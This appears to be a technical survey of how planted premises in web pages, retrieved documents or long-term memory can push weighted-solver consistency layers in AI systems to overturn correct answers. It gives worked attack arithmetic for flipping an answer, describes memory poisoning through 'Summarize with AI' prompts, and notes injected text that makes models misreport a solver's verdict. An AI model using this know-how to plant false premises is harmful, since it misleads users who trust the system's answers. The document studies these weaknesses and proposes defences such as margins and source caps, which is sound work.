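# How planted premises can make an AI's consistency checks overturn correct answers

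## What a consistency layer does and where outside text reaches it

Language models sometimes contradict themselves when answering related questions. For example, a model may say that a swallow is a bird and then that it has gills. A consistency layer compares a model's answers with related facts and rules, called premises, and changes or rejects the answers that conflict with them. When the premises are accurate, the layer can correct the model's mistakes. But if some premises come from text that strangers can write, a stranger can make the layer overturn a correct answer.

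Suppose a user asks whether a swallow is a bird and the model answers yes. The layer stores this answer with a weight of 0.9, which is the penalty for rejecting it. It also stores three rules, each with a weight of 1.0: no bird has gills, no bird has fins, and no bird lays its eggs under water. Someone has edited a web page that the system consults so that it says swallows have gills, have fins and lay their eggs under water. Each of these statements gets a weight of only 0.4. But keeping the correct answer means rejecting all three, for a total penalty of 1.2, while the penalty for rejecting the answer is 0.9. The layer therefore rejects the answer, and the system tells the user that a swallow is not a bird. Two planted statements would not have been enough, because the penalty for rejecting both is only 0.8.

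The numbers are only illustrative, but the method is real. *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) stored a question-answering model's yes-or-no answers, weighted each by the model's confidence in it, and passed them to a solver together with weighted rules. The solver searched for the assignment of true and false with the smallest total penalty (the weighted MaxSAT problem), and the system flipped any stored answer that differed from that assignment. In the paper's swallow example, the solver correctly reverses the model's answer that a swallow is a fish, because it conflicts with too much else. The system also gave the model stored beliefs as context for new questions. When the context included the belief that swallows are not fish, the model no longer answered that they have gills. A false stored belief could affect later answers in the same way.

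In BeliefBank, the beliefs came from the model and the researchers drew the 2,612 rules from two existing databases, so no outsider could insert a premise while the system ran. Later designs differ in how they settle a conflict. In *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026), a language model proposes a repair, which may change the current answer or retract earlier ones, and the system accepts the repair only if a solver finds that what remains is consistent. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) describes a system that tries to keep the largest set of claims that can all be true together. This criterion favours whichever side has more claims, so it is vulnerable if one side can add as many as it likes.

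Amazon's cloud division, AWS, already sells a checking component of this kind, described in *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* The customer uploads a document of rules, which the service turns into formal logic. Language models then translate each new response into the same logic for comparison. The service returns findings, and the customer's application decides whether to show, rewrite or question the response. According to the documentation, the checks give no protection against manipulated input and validate such content "as-is".

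### What the model reads

A language model answers from its context, which is all the text in its current input. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, divide the context into a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the user's message, and any number of data segments. The data segments can be web pages, software tool output, retrieved documents or the contents of a memory.

Retrieved documents come from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system searches a document collection for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the context before the model answers. This lets a model use a company's internal files or that morning's news without further training. Anyone who can write to the collection can therefore put text into the model's context whenever a user's question retrieves it.

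Long-term memory carries text from one conversation to the next. Assistants use it to keep personal preferences, details of past projects, and explicit instructions such as a request to cite sources (Microsoft, 2026). Some entries are saved because a user asked for them. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes others that are created when the model follows a system prompt instruction to save whatever seems relevant, or when the software condenses a long session into notes. The material the model saves as relevant may come from an email or a web page. Current systems have no robust way to track where an entry came from, so when a later question brings it back, it appears to the assistant as something it already knows.

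All of this reaches the model as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with a database. A programmer can mark part of a database query as data, and the engine will never run that part as a command. A language model has no such mechanism, because all it does is predict the next token from the text so far. Developers do train models to give the system prompt precedence, and the vendor documents that Damianakis and Psounis summarize give retrieved documents, tool outputs and automatically saved memories no authority to issue instructions. But training only instils a tendency, which text in the wrong place can still overcome. Damianakis and Psounis report that the field now broadly regards the problem as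 one to contain, with no real solution in sight.

### Changing the task and changing the evidence

Prompt injection is text meant to change what a model does or concludes, placed in material the model reads. Poisoning is adding false material to a document collection or memory that a model will later consult. The terms overlap, since a poisoned document may also contain an injection.

In many familiar cases, someone uses outside text to try to change the model's task. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to disregard its instructions and approve the candidate. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) defines prompt injection in general as instructions placed in external content to try to make a model do something the user did not ask for.

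An attacker can also leave the task alone and change what the model reasons from. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, a BBC technology reporter, Germain, describes an article on a little-read personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, with Germain in first place. Within 24 hours, by Germain's account, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking to anyone who asked. Both systems were still doing their task, answering a question from what they could find. Planted premises work in the same way. They are facts or rules that an attacker has put into the context, a retrieved document or memory for the layer to use.

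*Too Fast to Doubt?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of planted answers and planted evidence. The researchers built 1,440 simulated web pages, each with a small calculation, and changed only one outside comment on the page. In one task, A is 2, B is 3, and the model must click a button to say whether A is greater than B. One version of the comment asserted that A is greater. Another claimed that A stood for −2 and B for −3, from which the same wrong answer follows by correct arithmetic. The four models tested, which choose an action without writing out their reasoning, averaged 91.0% accuracy on clean pages. In 81.2% of cases, at least one of the two comments led to the specific wrong click the attacker wanted.

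False evidence worked best on easy tasks, because there the models could reliably compute the wrong result from the wrong values. Telling the models to weigh outside claims against the page's own records made them less likely to accept a bare false answer, but it made false evidence more effective in three of the four. The four models were unusually quick to answer, so the 81.2% is not a figure for language models in general. On 48 matched tasks, a model with the same base as one of the four got 95.83% of the poisoned pages right when allowed an average of fewer than 30 tokens of reasoning, against 38.54% without reasoning. That model had the true values of A and B on the page, but a consistency layer often has no such record. Its solver is also as good at arithmetic as any program can be, and false evidence did the most damage where the arithmetic was reliable.

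A planted premise can be a rule as well as a fact. *Reasoning Hijacking* (Liu, Tang and Tung, 2026) gives the example of an email containing a notice that only messages with active links now count as spam. A filter that adopts this rule will still filter spam, but with the wrong definition.

Ranking texts by authority does little against planted premises. The rankings govern which texts may give instructions, but a retrieved document doesn't need to give any, since the system fetched it to supply facts. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) points out that untrusted sources may hold information the task needs, so defenses that shut them out altogether can spoil the answer. Filters that look for suspicious wording are not much help either. OpenAI concedes that detecting a well-made attack becomes as hard as detecting a lie, often without the context needed to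 judge it.

### From text to answer in five steps

Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, split the joint work of a language model and a solver into formalization, decision and narration. A layer that uses weighted premises from outside also has to take in the text and assign each premise a weight before the solver runs. An attacker's reach differs at each of these five steps.

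The attacker has the most freedom at the first stage, where text enters the system. Instead of the edited page about swallows, the attacker could use an email, a comment under someone else's article, a shared file or a note in memory. The system must still pick the text up, which for RAG means that the search must rank the passage highly enough for the user's question.

Formalization turns sentences into facts and rules that a solver can use. "Swallows breathe through gills" becomes the statement that a swallow has gills, marked true. A language model usually does the translating. The attacker cannot alter that model but does choose the sentences it translates. *CPUNeSy* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier systems that pair a language model with a solver and finds that they tested a badly supported premise only by whether the solver could still run, without checking whether the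 source supported it. Even a check against the source would not catch the swallow premise, because it matches the page. Translation errors can also block the attack. Huang and Deng cite a test in which a strong model formalized only 38 of 150 statements perfectly, so a planted sentence may come out garbled or never become a usable premise.

Next, the layer gives each premise a weight. Kassner and colleagues took the weights of beliefs from the model's confidence and tuned the weights of rules on 1,072 facts with known answers. Neither method settles how much weight a sentence from a web page should get, so a designer has to use something else, such as a model's estimate of how plausible the sentence is, a score for its source, or one flat value for everything. An attacker can't set the weight directly but can supply whatever it depends on, such as confident wording, apparent statistics, a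 respectable-looking source, or simply more statements. Over 60 days, Microsoft researchers collected 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies, many of them behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, that tried to make assistants remember a company as a trusted or authoritative source. The prompts' effect varied between assistants and over time. In a layer that weighs premises by their source, a memory entry like this could raise the weight of everything the company publishes.

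The solver then decides. The attacker has no access to the solver but doesn't need it. In the swallow example, the solver made no error, because rejecting the answer was optimal given those premises and weights. Rechecking its work or using a better solver would produce the same result. Li, Qiu and colleagues observe that a valid derivation from a premise that misstates its source is as convincing as a chain of reasoning the model made up.

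Narration is the step in which a language model puts the solver's result into words for the user. If the planted text is still in the context, the attacker has another chance to change the answer. Huang and Deng tested five open models and found that injected text could make them reverse the solver's conclusion in their answer to the user, sometimes while still quoting the solver's verdict correctly. Ordinary code can prevent this by printing the conclusion that follows from the verdict. This would not help in the swallow example, because the code would print the solver's conclusion that a swallow is not a bird.

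### What the attacker can and cannot do

The attacker considered here can write to at least one source the system reads, but cannot change the model, the solver or the system's own instructions. Huang and Deng assume much the same, and add that the attacker cannot run code. They also assume that the formula faithfully represents the user's question, so that a correct verdict from the solver always gives the true answer. With planted premises, however, the solver's verdict can be correct for the premises it receives and the answer can still be false.

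For memory, Dash and colleagues exclude attackers who can open the memory store or send messages as the user. The attacker has to place text where the assistant will come across it and rely on the assistant to save it. The buttons Microsoft describes are a borderline case, because a click opens the assistant with a message already filled in, and the words of the company behind the button arrive as the user's message. That company still can't open the memory store, and the saved entry will influence later answers in the same way however it got there.

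Write access to one source is easy to get, and insiders may already have it. Chang and colleagues point out that a system's policy may treat an email from a colleague as trusted but not the same words from a stranger. They also describe how a malicious rule from an untrusted document can be saved to memory and later return to the context as trusted guidance. A limit that applies only to untrusted sources would miss both cases.

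Some systems limit what an attacker can change. In the service that AWS documents, the customer tests the rules and then deploys a fixed version, so later text can distort the statements under review but cannot add a rule. The premises are most exposed when a layer builds them anew from whatever it retrieves.

Studies differ more in how much the attacker knows. Li, Wu and colleagues gave their attacker the type of task, the records on the page and the correct answer, while Dash and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew nothing about the model or the contents of its memory. Such knowledge helps a good deal against a weighted solver. An attacker who knew the weights in the swallow example could work out that three statements would be enough, but without the weights would have to guess, or plant more than necessary at a greater risk of being noticed.

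## How a weighted solver chooses which belief to change

As in the swallow example, a weighted MaxSAT solver changes whichever beliefs result in the lowest total penalty. It has no other information about the world.

MaxSAT is a variant of satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether some combination of true and false values meets every logical condition in a set. Solvers take each condition as a clause, a list of alternatives joined by "or", at least one of which must be true. For example, the rule that dogs have tails, applied to a poodle, becomes "a poodle has a tail, or a poodle is not a dog". When no combination satisfies every clause, a MaxSAT solver looks for the one that satisfies the most.

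The weighted version can also contain hard clauses, which every solution must satisfy. Each soft clause has a weight, and the best solution breaks the smallest total weight of soft clauses. Orvalho, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2026) give this definition in *Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability*.

### Settling a conflict by hand

The question-answering model in BeliefBank answered yes when asked whether a pine is a plant, and yes again when asked whether it is a vertebrate. One of the system's rules excludes being both. Suppose the weights are 0.7 for "plant", 0.8 for "vertebrate" and 1.0 for the rule (the numbers are invented, the conflict is real). There are four combinations to compare:

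| A pine is a plant | A pine is a vertebrate | What the combination breaks | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | the rule | 1.0 |
| true | false | the "vertebrate" answer | 0.8 |
| false | true | the "plant" answer | 0.7 |
| false | false | both answers | 1.5 |

The third option has the lowest penalty, so the solver wrongly labels a pine as a vertebrate and not a plant. If the rule had a weight of only 0.5, leaving the contradiction in place would have the lowest penalty.

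Now add a third answer, that a pine is a tree, with a weight of 0.9, and a rule that every tree is a plant, with a weight of 1.0. Giving up "plant" now means either giving up "tree" as well, for a total weight of 1.6, or breaking the new rule, for a total of 1.7. Giving up "vertebrate" still loses a weight of only 0.8, so the solver correctly rejects it, even though the model was more confident in it than in "plant". This is roughly what happened in the real case. Kassner and colleagues report that the solver kept "plant" because rejecting it would have clashed with many other answers, including that a pine is a tree.

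The approach depends on correct beliefs having more support of this kind than mistaken ones, but the solver can't check whether they do. If the extra answers and rules had supported "vertebrate", the solver would have used the same arithmetic and kept the mistake.

### Rules written in advance

BeliefBank stores each belief as a sentence, a label of true or false, and a weight between 0 and 1, such as "a poodle is a dog", true, 0.9. Each rule links the labels of two sentences and has its own penalty. The solver balances breaking as few rules as possible against keeping the model's answers unchanged. A scaling factor, λ, sets this balance by multiplying all of the model's confidences. With λ close to zero, the rules could overturn almost any answer, and with a very large λ they could overturn none. The researchers fitted λ to a separate set of facts with known answers.

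All the rules share two weights. One applies to forward rules (a dog has a tail) and to exclusions (a bird is not a fish). The other applies to weaker backward rules, such as "anything with a tail is a dog, or a cat, or one of the other animals with tails". The backward rules are included because a solver could otherwise obey every forward rule by marking every statement false.

The test covered 85 animals and plants and 12,525 facts about them. The 2,612 rules consisted of 1,836 implications and 388 exclusions, each exclusion counted once in either direction. The model, Macaw, answered the questions in ten batches, and after each batch the solver went over all the answers so far. These were the scores after the last batch:

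| Setup | F1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 69.3 | 72.5 |
| Model with random stored beliefs about the same animal or plant as context | 77.8 | 72.3 |
| Model with the most relevant stored beliefs as context | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| Solver | 85.8 | 96.0 |
| Solver and relevant stored beliefs | 86.6 | 97.0 |

F1 measures accuracy by combining the share of statements marked true that really are true with the share of true statements that the system found. Consistency measures how often the system accepts a rule's conclusion when it accepts the rule's condition.

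The solver alone raised F1 by more than 16 points, which is a large gain, but the test suited the solver. Macaw labelled far too many statements true. It recognized about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of the statements it labelled true were true, and it even accepted that a poodle is a bathroom. Exclusion rules are good at removing mistakes like that. The answer key also favoured the solver, because the rules the solver enforced had produced much of the key. People labelled only the facts that no other fact implied, and the researchers derived the remaining labels by applying the rules.

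The second and third rows of the table show the effect of feedback, which adds three stored beliefs to each question. The system selects them by checking which beliefs would clash most with a yes and which with a no. For the question "Is a poodle an animal?", it selects "a poodle is a dog" and "a poodle is a mammal", because a no would contradict both.

The quality of the stored beliefs mattered more than their number. In one variant, the researchers asked every question again with context chosen from the model's raw answers to all the other questions. This gave the model far more material to draw on, but F1 reached only 74.5. In another, a person corrected all the bad beliefs after the first batch, an average of six. By the end, F1 and consistency had each risen by 2 points more than the corrections alone accounted for. A few false entries could presumably affect other answers in the same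 way.

### Rules supplied by a model

Collecting rules by hand limits a system to the topics someone has prepared. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) introduced ConCoRD, a system that estimates the links between answers as it goes. It uses a natural language inference (NLI) model to predict whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Each prediction becomes a soft condition, and the solver looks for the best set of answers under all of them.

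The confidence of each judgment determines the penalty for overriding it. The paper writes the calculation as a product of probabilities, but taking logarithms turns it into a sum of penalties. The penalty for overriding a judgment held with confidence p is then −ln(1 − p), which is 2.3 at 90% confidence, 4.6 at 99% and 6.9 at 99.9%. In BeliefBank, no single belief could have a weight above 1 before scaling. ConCoRD has no ceiling, so one very confident judgment can outweigh several fairly confident ones. A setting called β shifts the balance between the model's own confidence and the NLI judgments. The researchers found it more important to tune than their other setting, a threshold below which the system discards a judgment.

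On the BeliefBank questions, ConCoRD used estimated rules to raise the F1 of the larger of two Macaw models from 85.5 to 93.1 and its consistency from 87.1 to 94.7. With the hand-collected rules behind the answer key, F1 reached only 90.5, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on using those rules. These figures aren't comparable with the original BeliefBank results, because Mitchell and colleagues counted 12,636 facts and 4,060 rules and started from much higher baselines.

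ConCoRD can also link answers to a passage of outside text. When one model was asked for Australia's first capital, its top answer was Canberra. The researchers supplied a sentence stating that Melbourne was the initial capital after the 1901 federation, and the system switched to Melbourne, which was correct. They had fixed the outside sentence as true, so the solver could change the answer or incur the penalty for ignoring the link between answer and sentence, but it could not reject the sentence.

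That was safe in the experiment because every sentence came from a document known to contain the answer. The gains were still small. Over 2,713 questions, the largest of three models went from an F1 of 0.332 to 0.351, and the best possible choice among its candidate answers would have scored 0.423. The solver could choose only among the model's four leading candidates, so a false sentence could promote a wrong answer that the model had already considered but could not introduce a new one.

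*Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) describes REFLEX, a system that has the model write the rules itself. REFLEX turns each option of a multiple-choice question into a statement, then prompts the model for reasons that would make the statement true. For "giraffes give live birth", the model generates the reasons that a giraffe is a mammal and that mammals give live birth. REFLEX then prompts the model to judge whether each reason is true and whether the reasons together imply the statement. It uses the answers to set the weights. It then prompts for reasons for the reasons, up to five levels deep, which produces a network of more than 350 statements for an average question.

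The system also pairs each statement with its negation and adds an exclusive-or (XOR) condition, a soft requirement that exactly one of the two be true. A hard condition requires the solver to accept at least one answer option, and a soft condition discourages it from accepting several. When the researchers removed one kind of condition at a time, consistency fell most without the XOR conditions, from 96.1% to 90.4%.

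The weights in REFLEX rise steeply with confidence. The model's raw scores cluster near 0 and 1, so the researchers stretched the scale with an exponential formula. A statement with a raw confidence of 0.99 gets a weight of about 0.91, but one at 0.9 gets only 0.41. The curve is steeper for the rules that the model writes, which get weights of 0.71 and 0.03 at the same two confidences. At these weights, it would take about fifteen rules at 0.9 to outweigh one statement at 0.9.

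Kassner and colleagues tested REFLEX on three sets of questions whose answer keys had nothing to do with its rules. Consistency rose by 8 to 11 points while accuracy hardly moved:

| Question set | Questions | Consistency before and after | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 339 | 87.0 → 96.1 | 79.4 → 79.9 |
| OBQA | 500 | 88.2 → 95.9 | 74.0 → 75.0 |
| QuaRTz | 784 | 85.7 → 96.6 | 80.2 → 80.0 |

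The solver was very good at making the model's statements agree with each other, but this did little to make the answers right. Without an answer key, an operator who saw consistency rise from 86% to 97% could easily mistake that for an improvement in accuracy.

### Errors with no attacker present

In ordinary use, all three systems sometimes replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, or a better answer with a worse one. The researchers' accounts of these mistakes are useful because nobody was trying to cause them.

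In BeliefBank, the solver reversed the model's correct answer that a rat is not a cat. Other stored beliefs, including that rats catch mice and have tails, each gave a weak reason to count a rat as a cat. Together they outweighed both the model's answer and a strong condition that a rat is not a feline. The backward rules probably caused this, since "anything with a tail is a dog, or a cat, or …" gives a little support to every animal on its list. Rats do have tails, so even a true premise can add weight to a wrong answer. Kassner and colleagues concluded that the method is sensitive to the number of conditions as well as their weights, even after automatic tuning.

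Mitchell and colleagues describe a related problem in ConCoRD. Suppose a belief implies twenty other statements, and the system labels seventeen of them true and three false. Each false statement adds a penalty for keeping the belief, but the true ones add nothing in its favour, so a few spurious links can overturn a well-supported belief. Their correction gives extra credit when a belief and a statement it implies are both true, and it improved results on every dataset. It helps only if the system has examined the supporting statements.

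Feedback produced a different kind of error, one that did not involve the solver. An early wrong answer from the model left "a poodle is not a mammal" in BeliefBank's store. When the system later supplied just that sentence as context, the model changed its answer to whether a poodle is a dog from yes to no.

The steep weights in REFLEX make it hard for many weak rules to add up, but they don't protect against a few strong false beliefs. One question was which type of water reservoir could always provide fresh water. The model had correctly marked the river-delta option false, but it was also very confident that a river delta is a kind of water reservoir and that a water reservoir could always provide fresh water. Those two statements together imply the wrong option, so the solver switched it to true. The system also rejected the expected answer, mountain glaciers, because the model was confident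 that glaciers would not always be there.

Kassner and colleagues examined 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong. In about 30% of them, the system had failed to correct a false belief, as with the river deltas, and in about another 30% it had missed a rule that the right answer needed. Bad rules accounted for about 10%. In one of these cases, the model reasoned that some people don't mind not moving for an hour, that breathing is a kind of movement, and that some people therefore don't mind not breathing for an hour. REFLEX checks every rule before using it, but it does this by asking the same model that wrote the rule.

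### Handing the conflict back to the model

Newer models still contradict themselves. *Logical Consistency Under Pressure* (2026) tested eighteen of them, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 493 sets of related questions. GPT-4.1, the most consistent, answered 83.0% of individual questions correctly but was consistent across only 46.7% of the sets. A repair method that uses NLI judgments, as ConCoRD does, added 6.6 points on average. *Certified Coherent Reasoning for LLMs via Weighted MaxSAT and Belief-Revision Geometry* (2026) still uses weighted MaxSAT to pick the highest-scoring set of answers that can all be true, and adds certificates that let others check the result.

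Several systems from 2026 use a solver only to find the conflict and let the language model choose what to change. *LogicVault* (2026) translates each response into logic and checks it against all the model's earlier commitments. If it finds a contradiction, it sends the model a minimal unsatisfiable core, a set of statements that cannot all be true but would be consistent if any one were removed. Across six models, this reduced contradictions between answers by 78%.

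Sarkar (2026), in *From Errors to Proofs*, describes a simple way to find a core. The program removes one statement and checks whether the rest still conflict. If they do, it leaves that statement out for good. If they don't, it puts the statement back before trying the next. Suppose the list for the pine contains "plant", "vertebrate", the rule against being both, and "a pine has needles". The conflict remains without the needles, so the program drops that statement. Removing any one of the other three ends the conflict, so those three form the core. They have no weights, and the core shows only which statements conflict, not which one is false.

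The extra detail can help the model a lot. Sarkar gave two models scheduling and similar problems, some of which had no solution. When the weaker model was told only that the solver had found nothing, it invented solutions to 79% of the impossible problems. When it received the core, that rate fell to 7%. The stronger model invented none in either case. In one solvable problem, a work roster, the core listed seven conditions that could not all hold. The model reread the problem, saw that it had made one condition stricter than the text required, and relaxed it. Rereading can't correct a planted premise in this way, because the text itself contains the false statement.

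*Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* applies the idea to case files, each a fixed set of premises with several related questions. The model answers that a statement follows from the premises, contradicts them, or is unknown. When its answers conflict, the system considers only repairs that pass the solver's check. It prefers the repair that withdraws the fewest earlier answers, breaks ties by avoiding a change to the current answer, and breaks any remaining ties by choosing the simplest logic. In practice, it first tries changing or weakening the newest answer. If two attempts fail, it changes that answer to "unknown".

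With DeepSeek-R1, the solver again improved consistency much more than correctness. The share of question sets with no contradiction rose from 56% to 94%. Accuracy rose from 80% to 85%, but plain step-by-step reasoning without a solver already reached 84%.

A weighted MaxSAT solver would overturn an early answer if enough weight built up against it. Case-file repair instead favors earlier answers regardless of the model's confidence in them, so an early mistake can force a later correct answer to change. It protects the premises even more strongly, because it can revise answers but not the case file. If a false premise gets into the file, a correct answer that conflicts with it must change, however confident the model was.

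LogicVault includes a component for handling genuine changes in the facts, based on AGM theory, a standard account of rational belief change named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson. The theory requires a reasoner to accept the new information, remain consistent and change as little else as possible. *AGM-Bench* (2026) tested seven language models on 2,400 scenarios and found that they usually accepted the new information and stayed consistent, but regularly changed more beliefs than necessary, including unrelated ones. A model left to choose the repair may therefore give up more than the conflict requires. Accepting new information by default would also favour a planted statement that arrives after the correct answer.

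In the swallow example, three false statements together outweighed the correct answer. A program looking for cores would instead find three separate conflicts, each consisting of the answer, one false statement and one rule. A model that receives these conflicts one at a time could reject the false statement each time, however many there were, or it could abandon the correct answer at the first conflict. The outcome depends on the model's judgment, which is harder to predict than a sum of weights.

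*Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* counts claims without weights, which makes the correct answer easier to overturn. Two false statements about the swallow would be enough, because the solver would delete the one answer rather than both statements. The paper proposes weights as an extension, so that claims from less reliable sources would be deleted first, and warns that automatic deletion can suppress valid minority evidence.

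A MaxSAT solver also produces the final answers as part of its solution. When the model does the repair, it still has to write an answer, which may not match the repaired beliefs. Kawada (2026), in *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning*, tested this with 816 scheduling, seating and logic problems that added new conditions at each turn. Returning cores to the model, along with notes on other failures, raised accuracy by 1.8 to 15.0 points over the best alternative, and contradictions among the recorded conditions almost disappeared. Of the remaining errors, 98% to 100% were answers that contradicted a consistent record, such as putting someone on a Tuesday shift after agreeing that they couldn't work Tuesdays, so checking the record alone would have missed them.

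## How much planted evidence reverses a correct answer

A weighted solver rejects a correct answer when the premises against it outweigh the answer and its support combined. The number of planted premises needed depends on their weights and how they connect. The derivation below is new but uses only the definition of weighted MaxSAT.

### The flip condition

Let h be the correct answer that a whale is a mammal, with a weight w_h of 0.9. The attacker adds pairs of premises, each made up of a fact with weight f, such as "whales have fins", and a rule with weight r that makes the fact contradict the answer, such as "no animal with fins is a mammal". Genuine support can also come in pairs, such as the fact that whales feed their young on milk, with weight g, and the rule that any animal that does so is a mammal, with weight s.

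We assume for now that no two pairs share a statement. Once the solver has fixed h as true or false, it can settle each pair separately.

If it keeps h, the genuine pairs cost nothing, but every planted pair now contradicts h. The solver can end the contradiction by rejecting the fact, at a cost of f, or by breaking the rule, at a cost of r. It takes the cheaper option, so the pair costs min(f, r), the smaller of the two numbers. If it rejects h, the planted pairs cost nothing. It then pays w_h, plus min(g, s) for each genuine pair. The solver therefore rejects h when

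Σ min(fᵢ, rᵢ) > w_h + Σ min(gⱼ, sⱼ)

The left-hand sum covers the planted pairs, and the right-hand sum covers the genuine ones. If the two sides are equal, the result depends on how the solver breaks ties.

Suppose each planted fact has a weight of 0.8 and each planted rule 0.4. The genuine pair about milk, when present, has weights of 0.7 and 0.5.

| Planted premises | Genuine pairs | Cost of keeping h | Cost of rejecting h | Result |
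|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two pairs | 0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | kept |
| Three pairs | 0 | 1.2 | 0.9 | rejected |
| Three pairs | 1 | 1.2 | 1.4 | kept |
| Four pairs | 1 | 1.6 | 1.4 | rejected |
| One fact with three rules | 0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | kept |
| One fact at 0.95 with an unbreakable rule | 0 | 0.95 | 0.9 | rejected |
| Two pairs, all belief weights halved | 0 | 0.8 | 0.45 | rejected |

When a planted fact is paired with a rule, only the weaker of the two matters. Raising the planted facts from 0.8 to 1.0 would not help the attacker, because the solver would still break the rules at 0.4 each. In the swallow example, the facts were weaker than the rules. The planted facts about whales can also be true. Whales have fins, so a system that checked every planted fact against an encyclopedia would accept that one.

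In the fifth row, all three rules depend on the fact that whales have fins. The solver can resolve all three conflicts by rejecting that one fact, for a penalty of 0.8, whereas three separate pairs would have carried a penalty of 1.2. The solver keeps its answer, but the system now holds that whales have no fins, so even a failed attack can leave a false belief. In general, when premises share statements, the penalty for keeping h is the lowest total weight of any set of premises whose removal ends every conflict with h.

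If a rule is a hard clause, the solver can't break it and can keep the answer h only by rejecting the fact. A single fact that outweighs h is therefore enough to reverse the answer.

The last row shows the effect of halving λ, BeliefBank's scaling factor for belief weights. The answer's weight falls to 0.45 and each planted fact's weight falls to 0.4. The rules stay at 0.4, so each pair still adds a penalty of 0.4, and two pairs are now enough to reverse the answer. Lowering λ so that the rules can correct more of the model's mistakes also makes planted rules more powerful.

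Small changes in confidence can matter more than the number of premises. Under the steep weights in REFLEX, an attacker whose rules had a raw confidence of 0.9 would need roughly thirty pairs to overturn an unsupported statement with a confidence of 0.99. If the rules were also at 0.99, two pairs would be enough, provided the planted facts were as strong.

### One claim counted several times

Three planted pairs can all make the same point. For example, a page might say that whales have fins, that they swim with fins, and that fins grow from their bodies. If formalization turns these sentences into three statements, each with its own rule, the solver adds 0.4 for each, though a person would probably treat all three as one piece of evidence.

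The solver cannot do the same because it doesn't receive the sentences' wording. Kassner and colleagues note that BeliefBank replaces each sentence with a numeric identifier before passing the problem to Z3, a widely used solver. Z3 therefore treats two sentences with different identifiers as separate, however similar their wording.

Adding rules that force the three statements to be all true or all false would not help. To keep h, the solver would still have to reject all three facts or break all three rules, and the smaller penalty is still 1.2. Exact copies can cause the same problem because MaxSAT counts a clause each time it appears. Three copies of one fact and three copies of one rule also give a penalty of 1.2. To count the claim once, the system has to merge the copies before the solver runs and give the result one weight that does not grow with repetition.

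Other ways of weighing evidence have this weakness too. *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory* (2026) adapts ArgRAG, a method that treats each source as an argument for or against a candidate answer. When the arguments have equal weights and no links between them, the method always picks the answer with the most supporting sources.

*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (2024) presents openness to new arguments as a benefit. A person who disagrees with the system's verdict can add arguments or change the arguments' scores, and raising the score of a supporting argument never weakens the claim. These properties help people correct mistakes, but they can also help anyone who can get an argument into the system overturn a correct verdict.

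### A bound on any set of planted premises

Checking the flip condition requires knowing the weight of every planted premise, but a simpler guarantee uses only their total weight. The margin of h is the difference in total penalty between the best assignment that keeps h and the best one that rejects it. If the planted premises are soft and their total weight is less than the margin, they cannot flip h, however they connect.

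To prove this, let A be the lowest penalty for keeping h before the attack and B the lowest penalty for rejecting it, so that the margin is B − A. Let T be the total weight of the planted premises. After the attack, the solver can still use the old best assignment that keeps h, with any values for the new statements. At worst, this assignment breaks every planted premise, so its penalty is at most A + T. Every assignment that rejects h still has a penalty of at least B, because extra premises never lower a penalty. If T is less than B − A, then A + T is less than B, and the solver keeps h.

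An operator can find an answer's margin by running the solver twice, once with h fixed as true and once with h fixed as false. A source cap that keeps each source from adding more than that margin prevents any source from flipping the answer on its own.

The bound can underestimate how much planted evidence an answer survives. Without genuine support, the whale answer has a margin of 0.9. One planted pair has a total weight of 1.2, so the bound doesn't guarantee that the answer survives even one pair, although it actually survives two. But no better bound based on total weight alone is possible, because a single planted denial of h with a weight of 0.91 would flip the answer.

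A confident answer can have a small margin if the model also gives weight to a related false statement. In the earlier pine example, "a pine is a plant" had a weight of 0.7, and "a pine is a tree" added 0.9 in support. But the model also gave a weight of 0.8 to "a pine is a vertebrate", which has to be rejected to keep "plant". This lowers the margin from 1.6 to 0.8, so an attacker needs three pairs that each reduce it by 0.4, instead of five.

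The proof also assumes that the planted text does not change the existing weights. This assumption may fail if the model answers after reading the text. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) tested Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct on 995 questions it had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. Adding interfering text to the context reduced its accuracy on them from 100% to 33.8%. A system that measured confidence by agreement between attempts would have given all the original answers the highest weight. The paper argues that a robust belief should also fit the model's answers about neighbouring facts. Genuine pairs play a similar role in the flip condition. An operator can avoid part of the problem by recording the model's confidence before it reads any outside text.

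### When a source lies

Researchers studied a related problem in belief merging long before language models. Belief merging combines the beliefs or goals of several participants into one consistent set, and a participant may lie to get a better result. A merging rule is strategy-proof if no participant can gain by lying, even if they know exactly what the others will report.

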